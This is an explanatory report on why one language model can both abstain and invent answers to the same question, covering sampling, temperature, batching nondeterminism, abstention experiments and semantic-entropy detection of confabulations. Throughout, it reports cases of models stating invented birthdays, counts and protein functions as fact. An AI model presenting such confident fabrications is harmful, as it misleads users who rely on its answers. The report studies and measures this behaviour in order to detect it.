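# Why one language model both abstains and fabricates when asked the same question repeatedly

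## How the same prompt produces "I don't know" and an invented answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. When asked for a fact it doesn't have, it may decline to answer, or it may state something specific and false, which most of the literature calls a hallucination. The same model can decline on one occasion and invent an answer on the next, even when the question is the same word for word.

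In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that produced a different answer on each of three attempts. On 11 May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The model never declined to answer, although the prompt allowed it to, but three attempts are too few to rule out that it sometimes would.

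### From scores to words

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text so far. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, for "all", "the", "your" and "that", become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

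The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up in about a third of attempts. Either way, the program appends the token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a special token that marks the end. Sampling is more common in practice because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

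A setting called the temperature, written τ, adjusts how random the sampling is. The program divides every score by τ before applying the softmax, so that the probability of token *i* with score *u* is

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook's example, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At τ = 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, from 0.23 to 0.27. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

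The network does not change between attempts. If the weights, prompt and temperature stay the same, so do the probabilities of the first token, of the second token after each possible first token, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives every possible reply a fixed probability. A model and a prompt together therefore define a distribution over whole replies, and each reply a user sees, including each of the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave, is one draw from it.

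Hosted models show some variation even under greedy decoding, which should remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and limited-precision arithmetic can give different sums in different orders. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The differences are usually tiny, so they presumably matter most when two tokens are almost tied. Some current models don't give users a greedy setting at all. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

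### Ten draws from an invented distribution

In an invented case, a model at temperature 1 abstains on a question with probability 0.30 and gives each of ten wrong answers, A to J, with probability 0.07. Every reply is a single token, and the right answer has probability zero. The figures that follow are calculated from this case, not measured on any model.

Ten draws might produce D, "I don't know", H, A, "I don't know", D, J, A, "I don't know", F. Such runs average three abstentions, and 70% of them contain two to four. About 97% contain at least one abstention and at least one invented answer. The probabilities are identical before every draw, so this mix doesn't mean that the model was sure of D at one moment and at a loss the next.

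Greedy decoding would make this model abstain every time, because abstaining has a probability of 0.30 and each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.07. The abstention's score is higher than each wrong answer's by ln(0.30/0.07), or about 1.46. But the wrong answers together are more than twice as likely as the abstention, so a user who samples will usually get an invented answer. Whether the model abstains on this question therefore depends as much on the decoding method as on the network.

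The invented case also shows that the birthday exchange is weak evidence of how often DeepSeek-V3 abstains. If a model abstains on three draws in ten, three draws contain no abstention 34% of the time, and about 25% of the time they are three different wrong answers, as DeepSeek-V3's were. The chance of three draws without an abstention falls below 5% only when the abstention probability exceeds about 0.63.

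An idealised setting in Kalai and colleagues suggests one way training could produce a distribution of this shape. In the training text, each question of some kind receives its correct answer with probability α and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α, and no pattern links one answer to another, as with birthdays. Suppose a model has learned α but has never seen the answer to a particular question. Their set-up implies, though they don't spell out this step, that the model best imitates the text by putting probability 1 − α on "I don't know" and spreading α evenly over the candidate answers. With α = 0.70 and ten candidates, this gives the same distribution as the invented case, except that one of the ten would be right.

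In this idealised model, the 0.30 abstention probability reflects how often people decline questions of that kind, so it doesn't measure the language model's uncertainty about the particular answer. That uncertainty appears in the even spread of probability across A to J. The argument covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Later stages can raise or lower the abstention probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that accuracy-based scoring lowers it by rewarding guesses.

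### Why the first words matter

Real replies run to many tokens, and the model computes each token from the prompt plus everything it has already written. After "I don't", the word "know" is likely to come next and a date is very unlikely, but almost nothing except a date fits after "He was born on", whether or not the network holds any information about which date. So the draw that separates an abstention from an invented answer usually comes early. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) supports this for ten models, reporting that the first token and the full reply disagreed 2.4% of the time, mostly in replies that started on an answer and then reversed.

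Kalai and colleagues argue that errors come from fitting the distribution of language in the first place, not from producing text one word at a time. Any distribution over whole sentences can be rewritten as a series of next-word choices, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their account seems right as an explanation of why invented dates have any probability. Word-by-word generation still helps explain why two replies to the same prompt differ so completely, since a small chance difference at the first token largely determines the rest of the reply.

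### Abstentions, refusals and kinds of error

*Abstention* here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The literature often uses the word more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), applies it to any refusal to answer, and its five types of abstaining expression include disputing the question and answering cautiously with a disclaimer about risk. A model that won't explain how to make a weapon is making a *safety refusal*. It may well have the information, so its refusal isn't evidence of a gap in its knowledge.

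Some replies both decline and guess, such as "I can't be certain, but it may have been in June." Wen and colleagues' survey calls this *partial abstention*, and researchers can choose whether to count it as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on questions they can't properly answer, uses an automated judge that counts expressions of high uncertainty as abstentions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts "I am not sure but maybe" in the same class as "I don't know". A stricter judge would report a lower abstention rate on the same replies.

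A *fabrication* is a specific answer that the model states as fact without an adequate basis. It can be right by luck, as a guessed birthday will be about once in 365 tries. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a narrower term, *confabulation*, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random sampling. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. The paper distinguishes confabulation from *consistent error*, such as a common misconception that a model learned from its training data and repeats each time it answers.

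Arbitrary and systematic errors can overlap. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered either 2 or 3 each time. The answer was partly arbitrary, since it varied between trials, but the model never gave the correct count of 1. That error is probably systematic, because the model reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of separate letters.

A worse problem for readers is that definitions differ between papers. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that no rewording, instruction or decoding setting turns into a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty. If some variation recovers the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The table applies both sets of definitions to four patterns, assuming that rewording the question brings out nothing new.

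| Replies over repeated draws | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Wrong replies are confabulations | Semantic illusion |
| Different wrong answers, never right | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time | Consistent error | Confabulation |
| Wrong answers mixed with abstentions, never right | Wrong replies are confabulations | Expressed uncertainty |

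The invented case falls in the bottom row. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, a single abstention among the tested conditions keeps the whole question from counting as hallucination, even if most replies are confident inventions. Farquhar and colleagues' definition works better for studying a mixture of abstentions and inventions because it applies to the wrong replies themselves, so the rest of this report uses it.

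### Three readings of the mixture

Sampling explains how one distribution can produce two different replies. There are at least three explanations for why abstention has the probability it does within that distribution.

**A random choice near a threshold.** Perhaps the model has an internal measure of confidence, answers when it is high, abstains when it is low, and could do either in between. If so, a mix of answers and abstentions to the same question should occur mostly on borderline questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one, and measured its confidence from the token probabilities in the first round. In the fitted curve, the chance of abstaining is 50% at about 77%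 confidence. It changes gradually, falling by roughly 12 points for every ten-point rise in confidence.

The GPT-4o runs used greedy decoding, so the curve describes differences across questions rather than repeated draws on one question. The experiment therefore can't show that the model chooses randomly between abstaining and answering, even though the curve looks consistent with that. Two questions with equal measured confidence may get different outcomes because of something the measure misses, while each would get the same reply every time.

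**A faithful sign of uncertainty.** On this reading, the weaker the model's grounds for an answer, the more often it abstains. The same experiment gives this some support. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text or the features of the question's wording. But confidence alone accounted for only a modest part of the variation in abstention (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit).

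Kumaran and colleagues also intervened directly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to its internal activity. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is good evidence that something inside the network controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. They built the direction from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so adding it might directly affect the abstention option instead.

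A model may abstain because the prompt's wording makes abstaining a likely continuation, largely regardless of whether it could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) suggests this happens. When the "Unknown" option was removed, models that had chosen it got about 66% of the same items right, compared with 50% for guessing. Wording also had a large effect in Kim and colleagues' tests on two small open models. Among questions that a model had first got wrong, adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain cut the share they label confabulation from 0.36 to 0.04 and raised expressed uncertainty from 0.02 to 0.32.

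That second result could mean that the models abstain out of habit when cued, or that they were really uncertain but said so only when invited. We can't tell which from the labels. A question with even one correct reply counts as a semantic illusion, however many abstentions it also drew, so the figures don't show whether the extra sentence also made the models decline questions they could answer.

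## Repeated draws and temperature: the "Unknown" option experiment

In the invented case, the model always abstains under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it abstains on 30% of draws and gives each of ten wrong answers on 7%. It abstains less often as the temperature rises. The figures below are calculated rather than measured.

Dividing every score by τ before the softmax is equivalent to raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 the power is 2, so the abstention gets 0.30² = 0.09, the ten wrong answers together get 10 × 0.07² = 0.049, and the abstention's share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.049), or about 65%. At τ = 2 the power is 1/2, so the abstention gets √0.30 ≈ 0.548, the ten wrong answers together get 10 × √0.07 ≈ 2.646, and the abstention's share drops to about 17%. At very high temperatures, all eleven replies become almost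 equally likely and the abstention's share approaches 1/11.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a polemic against making model output deterministic, argues that a single greedy reply hides the distribution behind it. That is true here, since the greedy reply is an abstention but 70% of draws at temperature 1 are inventions.

The direction of the effect depends on the shape of the distribution. The table compares the invented case with two variants in which the total probability of abstaining at temperature 1 is still 0.30.

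| Temperature | One abstention (0.30), ten answers (0.07 each) | One abstention (0.30), one answer (0.70) | Ten abstaining phrasings (0.03 each), ten answers (0.07 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 16% | 16% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 17% | 40% | 40% |

When one rival answer is strong enough, abstention is no longer the most likely reply, and raising the temperature makes it more common. The same happens when abstention is split across many phrasings, because each phrasing is less likely than each answer. Abstention can also rise and then fall as the temperature increases. For example, if one answer has probability 0.40, abstention 0.30 and five other answers 0.06 each, the model abstains 0% of the time under greedy decoding, 34% at temperature 0.5, 30% at 1 and 23% at 2.

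In real replies, temperature acts on one token at a time, so the number of different first tokens among the abstentions matters most. "I don't know" and "I cannot determine" both start with "I", so they don't split probability at the first token. But *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* lists 17 tokens that open abstentions in its ten models, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Beyond". A model that spreads its abstentions over several of these could abstain fairly often when sampled but never under greedy decoding.

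### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested both repeated draws and temperature in an experiment they revised in October 2026. They mainly used 1,000 true/false logic problems, half from FLD, a set of synthetic deductions, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Each problem gives some facts and a conclusion, and the model reasons in writing before giving a label. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with the labels "True" and "False", then with "Unknown" as a third choice. Every problem had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was always wrong.

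When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The rate ranged from 15.4% for Gemini on FOLIO to 69.4% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD. Adding "Unknown" to four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect. The models chose it on 0.2% to 7.4% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

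The small multiple-choice effect does not generalize across models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on Arctic science questions with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 points on average, so the choice of model mattered far more than whether a correct answer was available.

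In one control, Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Models chose the random word nearly as often as they had chosen "Unknown", and abstention rates changed by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that the extra option triggers the abstention, whatever the option means.

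I don't think the control shows that much, because only the label changed. The FLD instruction still listed "true, false, or undetermined given the facts" as the possible verdicts, and the FOLIO instruction used "uncertain" instead of "undetermined". A model that judged the facts insufficient had only one label for that verdict, so it makes sense that the model used it. The control does show that the word "Unknown" isn't needed. A test of whether a meaningless third option attracts choices would need a prompt that never mentions a third verdict.

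The prompt's wording also makes the self-diagnosis result harder to interpret. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the problem was too hard for them or because there was too little information to determine any answer. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, which was wrong, since each problem had an answer. But the prompt had defined the third label as "undetermined", so a model that picked it had already said the information was insufficient, and the follow-up question mostly led it to repeat that answer. The mistake is therefore at least as much about the logic problem as about introspection.

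The 66% accuracy without the "Unknown" option came from a follow-up that also replayed the earlier conversation, told the model to take more care, said that the problem could be reasoned out, and demanded "True" or "False". Accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, which is indistinguishable from guessing, to 83.4% for the best combination of model and dataset. If we assume that a model either solves a problem or guesses at random, 66% accuracy means that it solved about 32% of the problems and guessed on the rest. So some abstentions were clearly unnecessary, but probably not most of them.

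The abstentions also seem to have tracked difficulty. The 66% is lower than the 79% these models averaged on all the true/false problems before "Unknown" was an option, although the two prompts differ. Abstention also rose with the number of deductive steps in an FLD problem (a rank correlation of 0.32). On separate problems where the facts didn't settle the answer, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time.

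Ling and colleagues place the cause late in the network and late in training. In the open model Olmo-3-7B, adding an "Unknown" option raised the probability of that answer sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers, and far more in a version trained on example conversations than in one trained only by reinforcement learning. They argue that the correct answer is still present in the middle layers and is overridden later, but they didn't measure this directly. When a separate classifier read the written reasoning behind the abstentions, it found support for the right label in 40.6% of cases and for the opposite label in 37.4%, which is close to an even split.

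The results for the three commercial models also need caution. A partner company provided access to them on its own hardware, and Ling and colleagues say this made the models perform very differently from the public versions.

### Three more draws

To test whether the abstentions were stable, Ling and colleagues took the true/false problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and sent the same prompt three more times. The model chose "Unknown" all three times on 66.1% of them. They calculated that this would happen 8.2% of the time if each draw were independent and the chance of "Unknown" equalled that model's overall abstention rate on that dataset. The 8.2% is the average of the six rates after cubing each one. They conclude that the behaviour is "not stochastic noise".

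The comparison rules out a model that abstains with the same probability on every problem. This is a weak result, because problems differ in difficulty and nobody would expect them all to have the same abstention probability. The model may still abstain at random on each problem, with a probability that depends on the problem. If every re-drawn problem had an abstention probability of 0.87 per draw, for example, the model would abstain three times in a row on about 66% of them (0.87³) and answer at least once on the other third.

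Abstention probabilities can differ between questions, and replies to the same question can differ from draw to draw. The 66.1% figure is good evidence of the first kind of variation but little evidence of the second. It would fit a model that abstains with probability 0.87 on every re-drawn problem just as well as one that always abstains on two thirds of them and never on the rest. If the draws on each problem are independent, the average abstention probability on the re-drawn problems must be between 0.66 and 0.87, give or take sampling error. The two models would differ on the remaining third of the problems. With a probability of 0.87 on every problem, most of that third would show two abstentions out of three, and only about 0.2% of all re-drawn problems would show none. With the all-or-nothing model, 34% of all re-drawn problems would show none.

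How the problems were selected also matters. The model had already abstained once on each, so their abstention probabilities were bound to be higher than average. A made-up set of problems shows how much difference this can make. The model abstains with probability 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the other half.

- A common coin at the average rate of 0.5 would give three abstentions in a row 12.5% of the time.
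- Three draws on every problem would give three abstentions on 36.5% of them.
- Three new draws on only those problems where one earlier draw was an abstention would give three abstentions on 66% of them.

The last figure matches the published one, and chance plays a part in every reply in this set. Selection also affects the 8.2% benchmark, because the models and datasets with the highest abstention rates supplied the most problems for re-drawing. Weighting the benchmark to match would raise it to about 14%, which is still far below 66%, so the conclusion that problems differ still holds.

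The re-draws show that the invented case is unlike most of these problems. Greedy decoding would make the invented model abstain, so its question would qualify for the test, but at temperature 1 the model would abstain three times in a row only 2.7% of the time. Abstaining must have been much more likely on most of the re-drawn problems.

### The temperature sweep

Ling and colleagues' other argument against noise is that abstention rates rose by at most 7.4 percentage points when they raised the temperature from 0 to 2. The rise was statistically detectable in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. They could run this test on only two models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, because changing the temperature had no effect on the answers of the other two commercial models. For Olmo, they also had to restrict each choice to the 20 most likely tokens, because without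 that limit its replies at temperature 2 never reached a final answer.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models controlling robots decline instructions they should not follow, found a similar result with GPT 5.4 Mini. The model's abstention rate was fairly stable between temperatures 0 and 2, rising modestly at the top of that range.

In the invented case, abstention falls from 100% to 17% over the same range. Real abstentions could still depend substantially on sampling despite the flat result, because the sweep reports an average over hundreds of problems, and individual problems can move in opposite directions. The made-up set of problems also shows this, if each reply is a simple choice between abstaining and answering. Greedy decoding abstains on all of the 0.9 problems and none of the 0.1 problems, for an average of 50%. At temperature 2 the abstention probabilities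 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the average is still 50%, but every problem has gone from a fixed reply to one that goes the other way a quarter of the time.

A small rise in the abstention rate is also consistent with this explanation. If a model abstains at temperature 1 with probability 0.9 on 35% of the problems and 0.1 on the other 65%, its average abstention rate rises from 35% under greedy decoding to 42.5% at temperature 2, about as much as the largest rise that Ling and colleagues measured. This doesn't show that their models behave this way, but it means that the net change in the abstention rate can't settle the question. The number of problems whose reply changed in either direction would be more informative.

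Direct evidence shows that averages can hide this much movement, although it concerns answers rather than abstentions. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, presented at the AAAI conference, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They tested 12 models on general-knowledge questions and 14 on medical exam questions, with some models in both groups. They counted a question as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives some of the general-knowledge results.

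| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 | Average accuracy, 0.3 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% | 25% | 11% | 59% to 43% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 65% to 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 83% to 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 81% throughout |

At temperature 1.0, Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy varied across the ten runs with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. Its answers were less stable. For half the questions, no single answer came up in nine or more of the runs. Accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions nearly cancelled out losses on others.

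The larger models were much more consistent, and Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that inconsistency is mainly a problem of small models. They also warn that larger models may have seen more of the test questions in training. The set-up probably matters too. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a longer version of the study, they report cutting most replies off after three tokens, so the models picked a letter without reasoning first. The prompt also offered no way to abstain.

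A consistency score also depends heavily on temperature. At temperature 0.3, the invented model would give the same reply, an abstention, at least nine times out of ten in about 84% of trials. At 0.7, it would give any one reply that often in less than 1% of trials. This makes it hard to choose a temperature for a detector of fabricated answers.

### Variation at temperature zero

A model's answers to the same question can vary even under greedy decoding. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other 8.

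The cause is rounding, which depends on the order of the additions, but researchers disagree about why that order changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines blames batch size instead. It rejects the scheduling explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. When its engineers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size did not affect the results, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate benchmark.

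Rounding can change a greedy choice only when the two best tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. With 16-bit numbers, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. In all 62 cases the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart, so one token was at most about 5% more likely than the other. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing, and neither did batching with 32-bit numbers.

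In the invented case, the abstention's score is about 1.46 above that of each wrong answer, nearly thirty times that gap, so batching at this precision would be very unlikely to turn its greedy abstention into an answer. A model would normally alternate between abstaining and inventing at temperature zero only if an abstaining token and an answering token were nearly tied at the point that determines which kind of reply it gives. Such alternation would therefore show that abstaining and answering are closely balanced, but not how unsure the model is between one answer and another.

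Longer replies have more chances for a near-tie. If changes occurred independently at a rate of 0.19% per token, a ten-token reply would have about a 2% chance of containing one, and a 1,000-token reply about 85%. A single change can alter the rest of the text. Yuan and colleagues found the largest effects in models that reason at length. They ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers. In one of their examples, the most likely next word on one run was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". On another run it was "have", at 46.65% against 46.64%.

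The effect is also erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in four kinds of batch. The reply changed only in a batch of 8 identical prompts, where it differed from token 58 onward. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the original text. Getting the same result a few times is therefore poor evidence that a hosted model will always give it.

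Ling and colleagues' models reasoned in writing before choosing a label, so small rounding differences had many chances to change their replies. Those differences can't account for the re-draws, however, because the re-draws used the models' default temperature, and ordinary sampling would normally have a much larger effect than rounding.

### Treating a changed answer as a sign of doubt

An extra option can also be useful when the model doesn't choose it. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random position among the options. They keep the answer if it stays the same and count any change as an abstention. They tested this on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

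On average, the method cut wrong answers from 40% of questions to 20%, and accuracy on the questions still answered rose from 60% to 68%. It also discarded some correct answers. The researchers' composite risk, the share of questions that end in either a wrong answer or an abstention where the original answer was right, fell from 40% to 29%. The benefit was largest on the hardest benchmark and close to zero where a model already did well, partly because there were fewer errors to catch.

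The strongest competitor to Second Guess was self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own answer. Its reported composite risk was 33%, which looks too low. For Llama on one benchmark, the published accuracy and error figures imply that self-evaluation kept only 58 of 80 correct answers, but its listed composite risk leaves out the 22 it lost. Second Guess therefore probably beats self-evaluation by more than the paper reports.

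The models hardly ever chose the new option. In total, the paper's counts show that the untuned models switched to "I don't know" on 32 of 1,600 questions (2%) and to a different answer on 439 (27%). Originally wrong answers changed half the time, while originally right ones changed 16% of the time. The 2% is consistent with the low rates that Ling and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. Ling and colleagues count choosing the option as abstention and ask whether that choice reflects real uncertainty. Second Guess instead uses the option to disturb the prompt and treats a changed answer as evidence of uncertainty.

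This somewhat supports the idea that a model's uncertainty shows up in its choice among answers even when it almost never abstains. Checking only for "I don't know" would have caught 21 of these models' 644 wrong answers, whereas checking for any change in the answer caught 322.

It is less clear what "I don't know" contributes. Inserting an option also moves some of the others to new letters, which can affect small models' answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't test an unrelated word in place of "I don't know", as Ling and colleagues did, or ask the same question again unchanged. Small models often changed their answers when Pinhanez and colleagues repeated the same prompt, so plain resampling might catch many of the same errors.

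## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement among sampled answers

Second Guess asks a question twice and checks whether the answer changes, which is a coarse test of whether a model has an answer or is making one up. Sampling ten answers gives a finer test, since naming one city ten times is very different from naming ten cities. Semantic entropy measures that difference. Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in June 2024 as a way to detect confabulations without knowing the right answer, and developers of newer detectors often compare their methods with it.

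### From ten answers to one number

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. An entropy over exact wordings would mislead, because a model that replies "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" has changed its words but not its answer. Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings instead:

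1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

If x is the question, s a possible answer and c a group of answers that share a meaning, then

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over every answer s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), over every group c

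The full sums cover every answer the model could give, which is too many to list, so the method uses only the sampled answers and rescales the groups' probabilities to add up to 1. It also replaces each answer's log-probability with an average per token, since otherwise a long answer would count as improbable just for being long. Farquhar and colleagues say this averaging has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

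For models whose token probabilities aren't available, a discrete version of the method uses the share of sampled answers in each group as that group's probability. It performed about as well as the full version. For example, the ten draws listed earlier for the invented case contained three abstentions, two Ds, two As and one each of F, H and J, so the groups have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is 1.70 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

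The invented model's true entropy, calculated from its known probabilities, is 2.22 nats. Estimates from ten draws are usually too low (1.66 on average here) because they miss some of the 11 possible groups of replies. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested corrections for this in *From Tokens to Semantics*. One correction estimates the number of missing groups from how many groups turned up only once. The ten draws above contain 6 groups, and this method estimates a total of about 8.6, still below the true 11. The corrections made little difference to how well entropy identified wrong answers.

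### Which answers count as the same

Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?" A second language model checks for entailment, and the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group.

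One example concerns STARD10, a protein that carries lipids between membranes. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, answered that it inhibits a cell-growth pathway called mTOR. Three of its further answers were that the protein regulates the cell's internal skeleton, that it suppresses the exchange of DNA during the formation of sex cells, and that it regulates lipid metabolism. No two of these mean the same thing, so the entropy was high and the method correctly flagged a confabulation. The lipid answer was the closest to the truth, but the entropy score applies to the question as a whole and doesn't show which answer to trust.

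Two-way entailment can also separate answers that a reader would accept as the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model answered "1 October 1998", and its samples gave either that date or just "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know.

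For short answers about people, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998". But it could also group "1 October 1998" with "3 March 1998" if "1998" came first, since both dates match "1998". Other kinds of output need other tests. For computer code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups programs by how they behave, regardless of their text.

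### Results on the models of 2023

The main experiments used six open models from 2023: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two and Mistral Instruct in one. The researchers tested each model on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics, for a total of 30 combinations. Some of the questions come with a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers left these passages out because the models made too few errors with them. For each question, they took a separate reply at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer.

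Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while naive entropy, which ignores meaning and uses the probabilities of the exact wordings, averaged 0.691. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model would answer correctly averaged 0.687. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

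The remaining method, P(True), averaged 0.698. It gives the model a list of its own sampled answers, asks whether its most likely answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score. The prompt includes up to 20 solved examples. Semantic entropy and P(True) start from the same samples, so the gap suggests that measuring disagreement among the answers predicted errors better than asking the model to judge them. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models have more information about what they don't know than earlier work had suggested, but fail to recognize that they have it.

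A more cautious reading is that the distribution of a model's answers contained information about its errors that was missing from its self-assessment when prompted. That may partly be a limitation of small, older models, because P(True) improved with model size. The 0.790 probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors, on which the samples agree.

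### Longer passages

A paragraph contains many claims, and sampling it again may change the topic instead of the facts. One version of a biography might turn to the person's family where another turns to their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke each passage into separate claims and tested each one:

1. A language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
2. The original model answers each question three times, with the text before the claim as context.
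3. The program computes the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
4. The claim's score is the average over the six questions.

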